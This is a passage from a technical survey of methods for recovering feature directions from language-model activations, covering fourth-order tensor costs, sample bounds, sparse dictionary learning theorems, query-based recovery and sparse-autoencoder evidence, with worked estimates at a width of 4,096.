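where $y$ is the centred activation vector and $C$ its covariance. Each token requires an inner product and the addition of a multiple of $y$, or about $4d=16{,}384$ operations. Memory holds only the covariance and the current vectors. For comparison, forming the tensor takes about two operations per distinct entry for every token, as many as 1.4 billion steps of power iteration. It pays off only if the search needs more steps than that.

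Janzamin and colleagues describe a similar approach for alternating least squares, which fits one set of vectors at a time while holding the others fixed. But each gradient in this approach takes about $r^2d$ operations, or $4.5\times10^{15}$ for a million components, and there is no theory of how many iterations it needs from an arbitrary start.

Another way to avoid fourth-order moments is to use generalized covariances, which are second derivatives of the function $K_x(t)$ at points other than $t=0$. Each is a $d\times d$ matrix of the form $\sum_iw_i(t)\,a_ia_i^\top$, with weights that depend on $t$. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* uses a number of these matrices proportional to $r$, so storing them takes about $d^2r$ entries. This saves a lot of memory when $r$ is small, but at a million components $d^2r$ is about $1.8\times10^{13}$, slightly more than the number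 of distinct entries in the fourth-order tensor. The paper's finite-sample experiments use 20 dimensions and 100,000 samples, far below the scale of a language model.

### How many samples an accurate tensor takes

Janzamin and colleagues explain that estimating a tensor can take fewer samples than it has entries, because an algorithm only needs the total error to be small in a suitable norm, not every entry to be accurate. The number of samples depends heavily on which norm must be small. Consider a fourth-order error tensor with independent standard Gaussian entries. Its largest value on unit vectors is about $\sqrt d$, its norm as a $d^2\times d^2$ matrix is about $d$, and the square root of its summed squared entries is about $d^2$. At $d=4096$ these are roughly 64, 4,096 and 17 million. Since sampling error shrinks as the inverse square root of the sample size, an algorithm that needs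 a small matrix norm takes about 4,096 times as many samples as one that only needs small values on unit vectors.

They report an explicit bound for a mixture model at order three. Each sample has one of $r$ hidden causes and gives three separate measurements of it. Each measurement is a random unit vector belonging to that cause plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate, so the noise is about 64 times as long as the signal at $d=4096$. With $N$ samples, the error in the estimated unit vectors is at most about $\sqrt{d/N}$, up to logarithmic factors, so only slightly more than $d$ samples are enough to make this error a small constant.

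Finding the individual components takes more samples. If the causes are equally likely, each component has weight $1/r$ in the average, so the error must be well below $1/r$. By this bound, that takes at least about $dr^2$ samples, or $7\times10^{13}$ for 131,072 components.

For activations there is less noise, because the linear model contains only other features. Suppose that $m$ features are active on a typical token, each with strength 1, and that their directions are nearly perpendicular. The centred activation then has length about $\sqrt m$, so a product of four of its coordinates is about $(m/d)^2$ in size. Averaging over $N$ independent tokens divides the random error in each entry by $\sqrt N$. As a $d^2\times d^2$ matrix, the error has norm about $d$ times as large, with a further factor of roughly 3 from the matrix's shape and symmetry:

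$$\|E\|\approx\frac{3\,m^2}{d\sqrt N}.$$

A feature that is active with small probability $p$ has a fourth-order weight of about $p$. For the error to be smaller than this weight, we need

$$N\gtrsim\frac{9\,m^4}{d^2p^2}.$$

A feature ten times as rare therefore needs a hundred times as many tokens. In Ma and colleagues' bound, rare features also affect the recovery of common ones, because $\sigma_{\min}$ cannot exceed the smallest weight when all components have unit length.

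If all features are equally common, then $p=m/r$ and the requirement becomes $N\gtrsim9(mr/d)^2$. With 100 active features out of 131,072, this gives about 90 million tokens. A similar calculation for the $d\times d^2$ flattening of the third cumulant gives about 400 million tokens. Under these assumptions, moving from order three to order four does not by itself require more data.

Using higher orders to look for more features requires more data. For even $k$, the same reasoning gives a sample size of roughly $m^{k-2}r^2/d^{k/2}$, ignoring constants. At the expected limit $r=d^{k/2}$, this is $m^{k-2}d^{k/2}$. With $m=100$ and $d=4096$, it is $1.7\times10^{11}$ tokens at order four and $7\times10^{18}$ at order six.

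### A fourth-order attempt on a language model

To estimate the total cost for a language model, we need to choose a target and make several assumptions:

- The model has $d=4096$ and eight billion parameters, and its activations follow the linear model exactly, with no other noise.
- There are $r=1{,}048{,}576$ features with random unit directions. This is four times the third-order limit $d^{3/2}$ but still within the range of Ma and colleagues' theorem for smoothed components.
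- The features are independent and equally strong, and each is active on about one token in 10,500, so that 100 are active at a time.
- The tokens are independent samples.
- The error in the flattened tensor must be at most a tenth of each feature's weight.

The last condition multiplies the previous requirement by 100. The result is $900\,(mr/d)^2$, or about 590 billion tokens.

| Step | Operations | Time at $10^{18}$ operations per second |
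|---|---|---|
| Running the model on 590 billion tokens | $10^{22}$ | 3 hours |
| Forming the fourth-order tensor | $1.4\times10^{25}$ | 160 days |
| FOOBI, at least | $10^{36}$ | 40 billion years |
| Power iteration directly on activations | $1.5\times10^{25}$ | 170 days |

The first row assumes two operations per parameter for each token. FOOBI's operation count comes from the $r^6$ term. It would also need to store about $3\times10^{26}$ numbers, which is equally infeasible. A better implementation might reduce both, but it would have to reduce them by many orders of magnitude to be practical.

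Power iteration is the only feasible way to find the components in this table. The estimate assumes 15 million random starts of 100 steps each, since finding all of a million equally likely components takes about $r\ln r$ successful attempts. All the starts can share each pass over the data. The method may also need fewer tokens, because it depends only on the error along the vectors it visits, not on the full matrix norm. But no theorem guarantees that random starts succeed at this rank, even with an exact tensor.

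The token count could also be much too low. Ma and colleagues' guarantee includes a condition number that is known only to be polynomial in $d$, and neighbouring tokens in a document are far from independent. Unequal feature frequencies would matter even more. If some features are 100 times as rare as the average, each active on about one token in a million, estimating them to the same accuracy takes 10,000 times as much data, or about $6\times10^{15}$ tokens.

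## Does sparsity let dictionary learning avoid the tensor limit?

The limits near $d^{3/2}$ apply to algorithms that receive only a moment tensor. A researcher who records activations also has the individual vectors, which contain information that averaging removes.

Suppose every activation vector contains exactly one feature, at strength 1, with no noise. Each sample is then one of the directions $a_i$, so the researcher only has to list the distinct samples. If the features are equally common, seeing every direction takes about 15 million samples for 1,048,576 features and about 280 million for $d^2$ features (16.8 million at $d=4096$).

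The average of $x^{\otimes3}$ over the same samples is a weighted sum of the tensors $a_i^{\otimes3}$. If the 1,048,576 directions are random, this tensor almost certainly determines them, but its rank is four times $d^{3/2}$, and no known efficient algorithm can decompose it. Evidence that the tensor is hard to decompose is therefore not evidence that the features are hard to learn from samples.

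The trick still works with a few active features per sample. Suppose the features are independent, their strengths vary continuously, and five are active on average. About 3.4% of the samples then contain a single feature. Two samples are parallel exactly when they contain the same single feature, so the researcher can recognize them. Roughly 500 million samples are enough for every feature to appear alone at least twice. But if 100 features are active on average, only about one sample in $10^{41}$ contains a single feature.

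### Clustering noisy samples

With noise, the single-feature example becomes a clustering problem with more groups than dimensions. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, giving it a length of about 64 at $d=4096$, and each feature has length 45. The squared distance between two samples of the same feature is about 8,192, with a standard deviation of 181. Between samples of different features, it is about 12,200, with a standard deviation of 255. Comparing distances therefore still finds the groups, even though the noise is longer than the signal.

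This method needs the squared distance $\Delta^2$ between the group centres to exceed the random fluctuations, which are of order $\sqrt d$. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) studies weaker signals, where $\Delta^2$ is only a power of $\log d$. It cites a polynomial-time method by Liu and Li that works at such separations even when the groups far outnumber the dimensions, so having more than $d^{3/2}$ groups is not a barrier in itself. However, the number of samples Liu and Li's method needs is a large, unspecified power of $dr$.

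Carpentier and Verzelen proved a lower bound on the number of samples $N$. In their construction, each sample contains one of $r=(d+1)^q$ directions, with a random sign, for a fixed whole number $q$. Low-degree polynomials in the samples cannot tell whether two samples share a direction if

$$\Delta^2\ll\min\left\{\Big(\frac{r^2d^{3/2}}{N}\Big)^{1/(2q+2)},\ \sqrt d\right\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. When $\Delta^2$ is only a power of $\log d$, these polynomials therefore need at least about $r^2d^{3/2}$ samples. The previous bound was $dr^2$. For $d=4095$ and $q=2$, there are 16.8 million directions and the new bound is about $7\times10^{19}$ samples. An exhaustive search would need only about $dr$, or $7\times10^{10}$.

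These figures indicate only the order of growth. At $d=4095$ the theorem applies only to polynomials of degree one, and the directions in the construction are far from random. Carpentier and Verzelen took them from an error-correcting code, chosen so that the data have the same moments up to order $2q+1$ as independent random signs. For $q=2$, the first five moments therefore contain no information about the directions. Random directions would affect lower moments, so recovering them may take fewer samples.

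The bound also applies to learning features from noisy activations in general, since one active feature per sample is a special case. It sets a minimum number of samples but doesn't limit the number of features. The shape of the noise may matter more. Carpentier and Verzelen cite statistical-query bounds for noise with unknown covariance. When there are polynomially many groups and their separation is only a power of $\log d$, those bounds rule out polynomial-time statistical-query algorithms, whereas such an algorithm exists when the noise is equal in all directions.

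### Comparing pairs of samples

Dictionary learning is the problem of finding unknown directions from samples that are sparse combinations of them. The dictionary is the matrix $A$ whose columns are these directions. Let $m$ be the number of features active in a sample.

Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, start by asking whether two samples have a feature in common. If the features in $\Omega$ are active in $x$ and those in $\Omega'$ are active in $x'$, then

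$$\langle x,x'\rangle=\sum_{i\in\Omega}\sum_{j\in\Omega'}s_i\,s'_j\,\langle a_i,a_j\rangle .$$

Suppose that every nonzero strength is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. If two samples share no feature, their inner product is a sum of $m^2$ terms with random signs, each about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so the total is about $m/\sqrt d$ in size. Each shared feature adds $+1$ or $-1$. With five active features per sample in 4,096 dimensions, $m/\sqrt d$ is only about 0.08, so an inner product above 0.5 in size almost certainly means that the samples share a feature. This test can miss a pair that shares two features whose contributions cancel.

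The algorithm then builds a graph whose nodes are the samples, with an edge between any two that pass the test. The samples that contain a given feature form a cluster, and every sample belongs to $m$ clusters. To separate the clusters, the algorithm examines groups of three samples. If all three contain the same feature, then the fraction $m/r$ of other samples that also contain it are probably connected to all three. If the three have no feature in common, another sample has to share a separate feature with each of them, which happens with probability about $m^6/r^3$. The first probability is much larger as long as $m$ is well below $r^{2/5}$, which is one of the theorem's conditions.

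Once the algorithm has the cluster of samples for a feature, the feature's direction $a_i$ is easy to find. These samples have variance of about 1 along $a_i$ but only about $m/d$ along a typical unrelated direction, so their top singular vector is close to $a_i$. An iterative step then refines all the directions together.

The theorem requires the directions to be incoherent, meaning that no two have an inner product above $\mu/\sqrt d$ for some small $\mu$. The number of active features can be up to a constant times the smaller of $r^{2/5}$ and

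$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\mu\log d}.$$

The theorem sets no upper limit on $r$. Arora and colleagues note that random directions are incoherent with high probability even when $r=d^{100}$. So when few enough features are active, the method can work with $r$ well above $d^{3/2}$, and even above the fourth-order limit of $d^2$. It also works with strengths of $\pm1$, for which the third-order moment tensor is zero.

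At the width of our example, however, $m$ must be very small. Among 1,048,576 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest inner product is about 0.11, which makes $\mu$ about 7. The expression above is then about 1, and the theorem multiplies it by an unspecified small constant. The pairwise test itself can handle a slightly larger $m$, but with eight active features, about half of the pairs that pass already come from unrelated samples.

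The number of samples required grows at least as fast as $(r/m)^2\log r$. For $r = 1{,}048{,}576$ features with $m = 5$ active, that is about 600 billion samples, ignoring constants. Comparing all pairs of samples would take about $10^{27}$ operations. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that these polynomial requirements are large and suggest ways to reduce them.

In return, the theorem allows features to be dependent, as long as any three are active together at most a constant factor more often than they would be if independent. By contrast, Arora and colleagues note that independent component analysis with more features than dimensions needs every set of four features to be independent.

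Each feature's strength must still average to zero over the samples where it is nonzero, which excludes features with only positive strengths. Subtracting one sample from another makes each strength symmetric but roughly doubles the number of active features. A second theorem drops the condition on signs, but the interference terms can then all have the same sign and add up to about $m^2/\sqrt d$. This lowers the limit on $m$ to about $d^{1/4}$, or 8 at $d=4096$, ignoring constants and $\mu$.

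### High moments when many features are active

If the random directions are already known, standard methods can recover the strengths even when $m$ is nearly proportional to $d$. But dictionary learning seemed to have a natural barrier at $m=\sqrt d$, where the interference between two samples is as large as the contribution from a shared feature.

Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, passed the barrier by using high moments. For an even order $k$, they consider the average of $\langle x,u\rangle^k$ for a unit vector $u$. They scale the strengths so that $\mathbb E[s_i^k]=1$ and assume that all mixed moments containing an odd power of a strength are zero. They also define a number $\tau$ that bounds the remaining mixed moments, such as $\mathbb E[s_i^{k/2}s_j^{k/2}]$. Roughly, $\tau$ is the fraction of features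 that are active. Under these conditions,

$$\sum_i\langle a_i,u\rangle^k\ \le\ \mathbb E\langle x,u\rangle^k\ \le\ \sum_i\langle a_i,u\rangle^k+\tau\,\sigma^k k^k ,$$

where $\sigma$ is a bound on the largest eigenvalue of $AA^\top$. If the directions are evenly spread, $\sigma$ is about $r/d$.

The high order makes the peaks narrow. If no direction $a_i$ has a squared inner product with $u$ above $1-\varepsilon$, the sum on the left is at most $\sigma(1-\varepsilon)^{(k-2)/2}$. For $\sigma=2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $k=30$, this bound is 0.46, whereas the sum is at least 1 when $u$ equals any $a_i$. The theorem does not assume incoherence because this argument works even if the directions are far from perpendicular.

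The error $\tau\sigma^kk^k$ does not shrink with more samples, because it comes from features that are active together. Barak and colleagues therefore needed a decomposition method that tolerates a constant error. They solve for a pseudo-expectation in which the moment polynomial is large, then multiply it by the squares of random linear functions to concentrate it near one direction. Each function increases the relative weight of one direction by only a constant factor, so the number of functions needed is proportional to $\log r$, and the running time is quasi-polynomial.

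When fewer features are active, samples can replace the random functions. The factor $\langle x,u\rangle^2$ from a sample containing feature $i$ is larger at $u=a_i$ than at unrelated directions by a factor of roughly $1/(\tau\sigma)$, so about $\log r/\log(1/\tau)$ such samples are enough. With 8,192 features and 1% of them active, that is about two samples. The algorithm isn't told which samples share a feature, but it can try enough combinations to find some that do. If $\tau$ is at most $d^{-\delta}$ for a fixed $\delta>0$, the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

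Ma and colleagues also achieved polynomial time when a small constant fraction of the features is active. They extract each component with the eigenvector step from their algorithm for random third-order tensors, so they do not need a logarithmic number of factors. The number of samples and the running time are both $d^{O(k)}$, where $k$ grows in proportion to $\log\sigma$ and to the inverse of the desired squared error. If the directions are well separated, the order grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, by another of their theorems.

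All these results assume $\sigma$ is constant, so $r$ must be proportional to $d$. If $r$ grew as $d^{3/2}$, $\sigma$ would be at least $\sqrt d$ and $k$ would have to grow with $\log d$. The permitted $\tau$ would then shrink faster than any power of $d$ and eventually fall below $1/r$, which would mean less than one active feature per sample.

Even with constant $\sigma$, the guarantee does not apply at practical sizes. In the example with $k=30$ and $\sigma=2$, the error term is below 1 only if $\tau<10^{-53}$. Barak and colleagues mention a sharper estimate that raises this threshold to about $10^{-31}$. With 8,192 features, even a single active feature makes $\tau$ about $10^{-4}$, far above both thresholds.

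### Reweighted covariances

Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, replace these high moments with a modified covariance matrix for each sample. For a chosen sample $x_0$, they compute

$$\Sigma_0=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\langle x_0,x_i\rangle^2\,x_ix_i^\top .$$

Samples that share features with $x_0$ tend to have larger inner products with it, so they receive more weight. This stretches $\Sigma_0$ slightly in the directions of the features active in $x_0$.

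With 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 256 features active in each sample, two samples share four features on average, but the interference in their inner product is also about 4, so a pairwise test would be unreliable. If we scale $\Sigma_0$ so that each feature in $x_0$ contributes 1, the background from all the other features is about $m^2r/d^2=64$. This background is proportional to $AA^\top$, and its unevenness alone is larger than the signal. But the ordinary covariance of the samples is also proportional to $AA^\top$, so Novikov and White subtract a multiple of the covariance to remove the background. The remaining interference is about $mr/d^2=0.25$, up to logarithmic factors.

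The top 256 eigenvectors of the corrected matrix then approximately span the same subspace as the features in $x_0$. These eigenvectors are generally mixtures of the features, so the algorithm finds individual features by looking for directions that lie in the subspaces of several samples. In the example, three samples have an average of $r(m/r)^3=1/16$ features in common, so about one in 16 groups of three samples shares exactly one feature. The subspaces of the samples in such a group intersect in a line along that feature's direction.

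These first estimates are rough but good enough to tell which features are active in each sample, because an active feature's estimated direction lies mostly inside the sample's subspace. The algorithm then re-estimates each direction from the samples that contain it. To do this, it determines the signs of the strengths, corrects the samples for sign, and averages them. The final error is about $\sqrt{r/N}$, up to logarithmic factors, and falls towards zero as the number of samples grows, whereas the polynomial-time guarantees from high moments give only a constant error.

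Novikov and White proved that the method works when the number of active features is nearly proportional to $d$. Their main example has

$$m=\frac{d}{(\log d)^{6+2\eta}},\qquad r=d\,(\log d)^{2+\gamma},$$

for constants $0<\gamma<\eta$. It needs about $d^4$ samples and $d^{10}$ operations, up to logarithmic factors. At $d=4096$, that is $3\times10^{14}$ samples and $10^{36}$ operations. Also, $(\log d)^6$ is about 330,000 at this width, so the formula for $m$ gives less than one active feature.

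The theorem has stricter assumptions than the earlier ones. The active features must be a uniformly random set, and the dictionary must behave like a random one on sparse combinations. Ignoring logarithmic factors, $m$ must be at least $\sqrt r$ so that any two samples share several features, and the refinement step requires $r$ to be at most $d^{3/2}/\sqrt m$. Together, these conditions limit the dictionary size to $r\le d^{6/5}$, or about 21,600 at $d=4096$.

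### Guarantees above $d^{3/2}$

Logarithmic factors are omitted from the samples and running times in this table.

| Result | Dictionary size $r$ | Active features $m$ | Directions | Samples $N$ | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | no stated upper limit | up to about $\sqrt d/(\mu\log d)$ and $r^{2/5}$ | incoherent | $r^2/m^2+rm^2$ | $N^2d$ |
| Barak and colleagues | proportional to $d$ | a small constant fraction of $r$ | $\sigma$ constant | $d^{O(k)}$ | quasi-polynomial; polynomial if $\tau\le d^{-\delta}$ |
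| Ma and colleagues | proportional to $d$ | a small constant fraction of $r$ | $\sigma$ constant | $d^{O(k)}$ | $d^{O(k)}$ |
| Novikov and White | slightly above $d$, at most about $d^{6/5}$ | up to $d$ divided by a power of $\log d$ | similar to random | up to $d^4$ | $N^2d^2$ |

Only the pairwise method of Arora and colleagues allows $r$ to be far above $d^{3/2}$, and it requires $m$ to be well below $\sqrt d$. The other results allow many more active features, but only for much smaller dictionaries.

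None of these sparsity-based guarantees covers the earlier fourth-order tensor example, with 1,048,576 features and 100 active at a time. In 4,096 dimensions, the interference between two such samples is about 1.6, which is larger than the contribution of a shared feature. In Novikov and White's method, the interference left after the correction would be about six times the signal. The features can still be recovered in principle from the fourth-order cumulant tensor if they are independent, but if they tend to be active together, neither the tensor guarantees nor the sparsity-based ones apply at that size.

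## What changes if one can query the network as well as observe it?

A researcher with full access to a network can change its activations as well as record them. They can replace the activation vector at one layer with any vector $x$, run the remaining layers, and read off a number, such as the score for one possible next word. Each run queries a function $f$ at an input $x$ the researcher chooses.

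In December 2025, Allen Liu published an algorithm that finds feature directions from such queries, even when there are far more features than dimensions. It assumes that

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\big(\langle a_i,x\rangle\big),$$

where the $a_i$ are unit vectors and each response $\sigma_i$ is an unknown function of one variable. Here $a_i$ is the direction along which the later layers read feature $i$. In the linear feature model, $a_i$ was the direction along which the network writes the feature, and the two can differ.

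The theorem mainly requires that the responses are Lipschitz, with slopes bounded by a fixed $L$, that the sine of the angle between any two directions is at least some $\gamma>0$, and that every query answer is within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the true value. The algorithm then finds, up to sign, every direction whose response is not close to linear, and reconstructs $f$ on a ball of any chosen radius around the origin. The time and the number of queries are polynomial in $d$, $r$, $L$, $1/\gamma$, the radius and the inverse of the target error. The directions need not be random, and $r$ has no upper limit.

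### Features as lines in frequency space

The method relies on the Fourier transform, which expresses a function as a combination of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector $y$ that points in the direction the wave varies and is longer for waves that oscillate faster. If a response depends only on $\langle a_i,x\rangle$, all its waves vary along $a_i$, so their frequency vectors lie on the line through the origin in that direction.

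Take two features in the plane, with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$:

$$f(x)=\sin(2x_1)+\sin(1.8x_1+2.4x_2).$$

The Fourier transform of $f$ is zero except at the four points $\pm(2,0)$ and $\pm(1.8,2.4)$. Dividing $(1.8,2.4)$ by its length, 3, gives the second direction, $(0.6,0.8)$. A response that is not a pure sine wave spreads its Fourier weight along the whole line through the origin in its direction.

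Liu multiplies $f(x)$ by a Gaussian window $e^{-\|x\|^2/(2\ell^2)}$ to keep the integrals finite. This widens each line into a tube of radius about $1/\ell$.

### Searching one coordinate at a time

A grid over a 4,096-dimensional frequency space would have far too many points to check, so Liu's algorithm measures the total weight in a slab. A slab contains all frequencies whose first few coordinates are close to chosen values. If its weight is negligible, the algorithm discards every frequency in it.

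Pairs of queries are enough to measure these weights. In the example, we query $f$ at $x-\Delta/2$ and $x+\Delta/2$ with $\Delta=(\delta,0)$, multiply the two answers, and average over many values of $x$. The result is

$$\tfrac12\cos(2\delta)+\tfrac12\cos(1.8\delta).$$

As $\delta$ varies, this average oscillates at frequencies 2 and 1.8, which are the first coordinates of the two frequency vectors. Varying both coordinates of $\Delta$ gives

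$$\tfrac12\cos(2\delta_1)+\tfrac12\cos(1.8\delta_1+2.4\delta_2),$$

so the second coordinate is 0 for the first vector and 2.4 for the second.

In higher dimensions, the number of slabs to follow could double with each new coordinate. Liu prevents this by choosing the coordinate axes at random and checking a full grid over only the first two coordinates, except for a small disc around the origin. The $r$ lines almost certainly remain distinct when projected onto this plane. If the grid is fine enough, each point outside the disc is therefore close to at most one line, and that line determines the other 4,094 coordinates. The algorithm follows at most one path from each grid point, so the number of paths is at most polynomial.

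### Why there is no limit near $d^{3/2}$

In the third-order tensor, the interference between random components has norm about $r/d^{3/2}$, which drowns the signal once $r$ is large enough. In frequency space, we can look at a point $t a_1$ on the first feature's line. The window reduces the contribution of feature $i$ there by a factor of

$$e^{-\ell^2t^2\sin^2\theta_i/2},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $a_1$ and $a_i$. For 16.8 million random directions in 4,096 dimensions and $\ell t=10$, these factors add up to less than $10^{-14}$. The corresponding value of $r/d^{3/2}$ is 64. If two directions are closer together, a wider window separates them.

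However, queries do not always help. If every response is $\sigma_i(z)=z^3$, then $f$ is the cubic polynomial $T(x,x,x)$, and querying it gives only the entries of the third-order tensor $T$. Liu's method fails here because the Fourier transform of a windowed cubic lies almost entirely within about $1/\ell$ of the origin, where all the tubes overlap.

The Lipschitz condition excludes a cubic response, since the slope of a cubic grows without limit. A Lipschitz response can resemble a cubic over a limited range, but the two differ at some inputs once the range is wide enough. Queries at large inputs can therefore supply information that the third-order tensor lacks.

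### Learning the same functions from random samples

A passive learner sees $f(x)$ only at random inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate, averaging $f(x)$ against suitable cubic polynomials in the entries of $x$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^r\mathbb E[\sigma_i'''(z)]\,a_i^{\otimes3},$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian number. Decomposing this tensor runs into the same limit as before.

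A learner can also estimate the Fourier transform at any single frequency from random samples, by averaging $f(x)e^{-i\langle y,x\rangle}$, but does not know which frequencies to try. Early in Liu's search, the two queries in each pair agree in all but a few coordinates, which two random samples in 4,096 dimensions will practically never do.

There is also a lower bound for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output $\max(z,0)$ for an input $z$. These networks have the additive form that Liu assumes. In *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020) studied statistical-query algorithms, which receive only averages over the data. They proved that, for Gaussian inputs and $r$ hidden units with arbitrary output weights, the complexity of learning grows as $d$ to a power proportional to $r$.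 This is a worst-case bound, so it does not show that random directions are hard to learn.

With queries, the same class of networks becomes tractable. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that works for all of them. It follows $f$ along a line and looks for points where the slope changes because a unit switches on or off. For example, let

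$$f(x)=\max(x_1,0)+\max(0.6x_1+0.8x_2-1,\,0).$$

Where $x_1$ is positive, the gradient is $(1,0)$ before the second unit switches on and $(1.6,0.8)$ afterwards. The difference, $(0.6,0.8)$, is the second direction. However many other units there are, they do not interfere as long as they switch at different points on the line.

Chen and colleagues do not assume that the directions are separated, so they guarantee only an accurate copy of the function. In their example, three parallel units cancel everywhere except on an interval of width $\delta$, which takes on the order of $1/\delta$ queries to find. Liu's separation condition excludes parallel units, and his method works for responses other than ReLU.

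Other query results restrict the number of features. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) recovers multi-layer networks with polynomial responses, but the weight vectors in the first layer must be linearly independent, so $r\le d$. Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022), in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, used second-order information for networks with between $d$ and $d^2$ hidden units. The matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at $x$ is

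$$\sum_i\sigma_i''\big(\langle a_i,x\rangle\big)\,a_ia_i^\top .$$

Such matrices, taken at many inputs, lie in the span of the $a_ia_i^\top$. As with fifth-order tensors, at most about 8.4 million of the $a_ia_i^\top$ can be linearly independent at $d=4096$, but Liu's method does not require them to be independent.

### Applying the theorem to a trained network

Suppose a network reads two features along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and multiplies their responses. The result can still be a sum:

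$$\sin x_1\,\sin x_2=\tfrac12\cos(x_1-x_2)-\tfrac12\cos(x_1+x_2).$$

Subtracting the constant $\tfrac12$ from each cosine term leaves the difference unchanged and makes the right side meet Liu's conditions. The algorithm would therefore return the directions $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, each at 45° to the features that the network multiplies. These directions correctly describe the function but not how the network computes it.

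An additive description is also easy to find if it only has to hold over a limited range. *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators* (2026) proves that every polynomial in several variables is a sum of polynomials that each depend on a single direction, and notes that the directions are not unique. Since polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, a good additive fit there is weak evidence that the directions are real features.

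If $f$ is a single hidden layer with known weights, we can read the directions from the weights without queries. The algorithm would be most useful for a function that many layers compute together, but such a function is less likely to be additive, because later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones. The researcher also has to know which layer's activation space contains the features and be able to set the activations there directly, because text prompts cannot produce every vector $x$.

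Even exact queries cannot identify the feature directions behind a linear response. For example, a slope of 1 along both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ gives the same function as a slope of $\sqrt2$ along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The algorithm could therefore miss a feature that later layers process only linearly.

Nonlinear responses are also partly ambiguous when $r>d$. Some numbers $c_i$, not all zero, then satisfy $\sum_ic_ia_i=0$, so adding $c_iz$ to each $\sigma_i(z)$ does not change $f$. Queries can still determine the directions, but they determine the responses only up to such linear terms.

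The proof also requires very large inputs and very accurate answers. Suppose $L=1$, the algorithm's accuracy parameter is 0.1, and we want to reconstruct $f$ within distance 1 of the origin. The proof then requires $\ell\ge400$, so a typical query vector has length about 18,000. The query error must be below about $10^{-34}$, while double-precision arithmetic has a relative precision of about $10^{-16}$. For 1,048,576 features, another inequality in the proof requires $\ell$ to exceed $10^{600}$.

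These values come from a proof meant only to establish polynomial bounds, and an implementation might work with much less extreme ones. But inputs far outside the usual range would be a problem for language models. Most of them rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each layer processes it, so very long vectors reveal little about how the network responds to ordinary ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of Liu's algorithm on a trained language model.

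Other query methods depend on a known architecture. Security researchers use queries to copy networks they cannot inspect. According to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), the closest earlier attacks exploit the piecewise linear structure of ReLU networks, and the number of queries needed for an accurate copy has limited their practical use. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives guarantees for recovering the parameters of softmax attention, which language models use to combine information from different words. Attention multiplies quantities that depend on its input, so it does not naturally have Liu's additive form.

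### Perturbing activations in language models

The closest experiment on language models tests candidate directions instead of searching for unknown ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activation vectors at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had almost no effect, so they recorded the angle at which the change crossed a threshold. They modelled the response to a perturbation $v$ as

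$$R(v)=F\Big(\sum_iw_i\,|\langle a_i,v\rangle|^p\Big),$$

where the weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and $F$ is a function of one variable.

If $p=2$, the sum is a quadratic form given by a $d\times d$ matrix. Like the covariance matrix, this matrix has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, so the network cannot be especially sensitive to each of more than $d$ feature directions. If $p>2$, the network can be especially sensitive to each of more than $d$ directions, and a mixture of two features has to be larger than either feature alone to produce the same response.

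| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Mean fitted $p$ |
|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 |
| Most active directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The directions from matched prompts also gave values of $p$ above 2 in five other models, but the effect is small. If we measure each direction relative to its own threshold, an equal mixture of two directions at $p=2.3$ needs a perturbation only about 5% larger than a single direction does.

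Imperfect candidate directions could explain part of this. In a toy network with known features, the fitted $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and fell towards 2 as the test directions moved away from them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also caution that something other than error correction may cause the resistance to small perturbations.

A high value of $p$ does not seem to be enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions that maximize $p$ turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features. Liu's algorithm cannot directly replace that search, because $F$ acts on the whole sum. The measured response is therefore not additive unless $F$ is linear. If $F$ were known and invertible, a researcher could apply its inverse to each response to recover the sum.

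## Do language-model activations meet the assumptions of the theorems?

Most theorems about moment tensors assume that activations are exact sums of features, and that the features are independent, similar in weight and randomly oriented. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so these assumptions are hard to test directly. Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction in activation space.

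Latents are an imperfect substitute for features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs with different random seeds on the same activations from each of ten models. Only 44–68% of a dictionary's latents had a close match in another run.

### Features that occur together

Without independence, the third cumulant becomes

$$\kappa_3(x)=\sum_{i,j,k}\kappa_{ijk}\;a_i\otimes a_j\otimes a_k ,$$

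where $\kappa_{ijk}$ is the average product of the strengths of features $i$, $j$ and $k$ after subtracting their means. Independence makes $\kappa_{ijk}$ zero unless $i=j=k$, which leaves $r$ powers. Three dependent features can contribute 27 terms, of which 24 mix different directions.

Suppose three features have strength 1 and each is active on 1% of tokens. On 0.8% of tokens it is the only one of the three, and on the other 0.2% all three occur together. Ignoring small corrections from subtracting the means, they contribute

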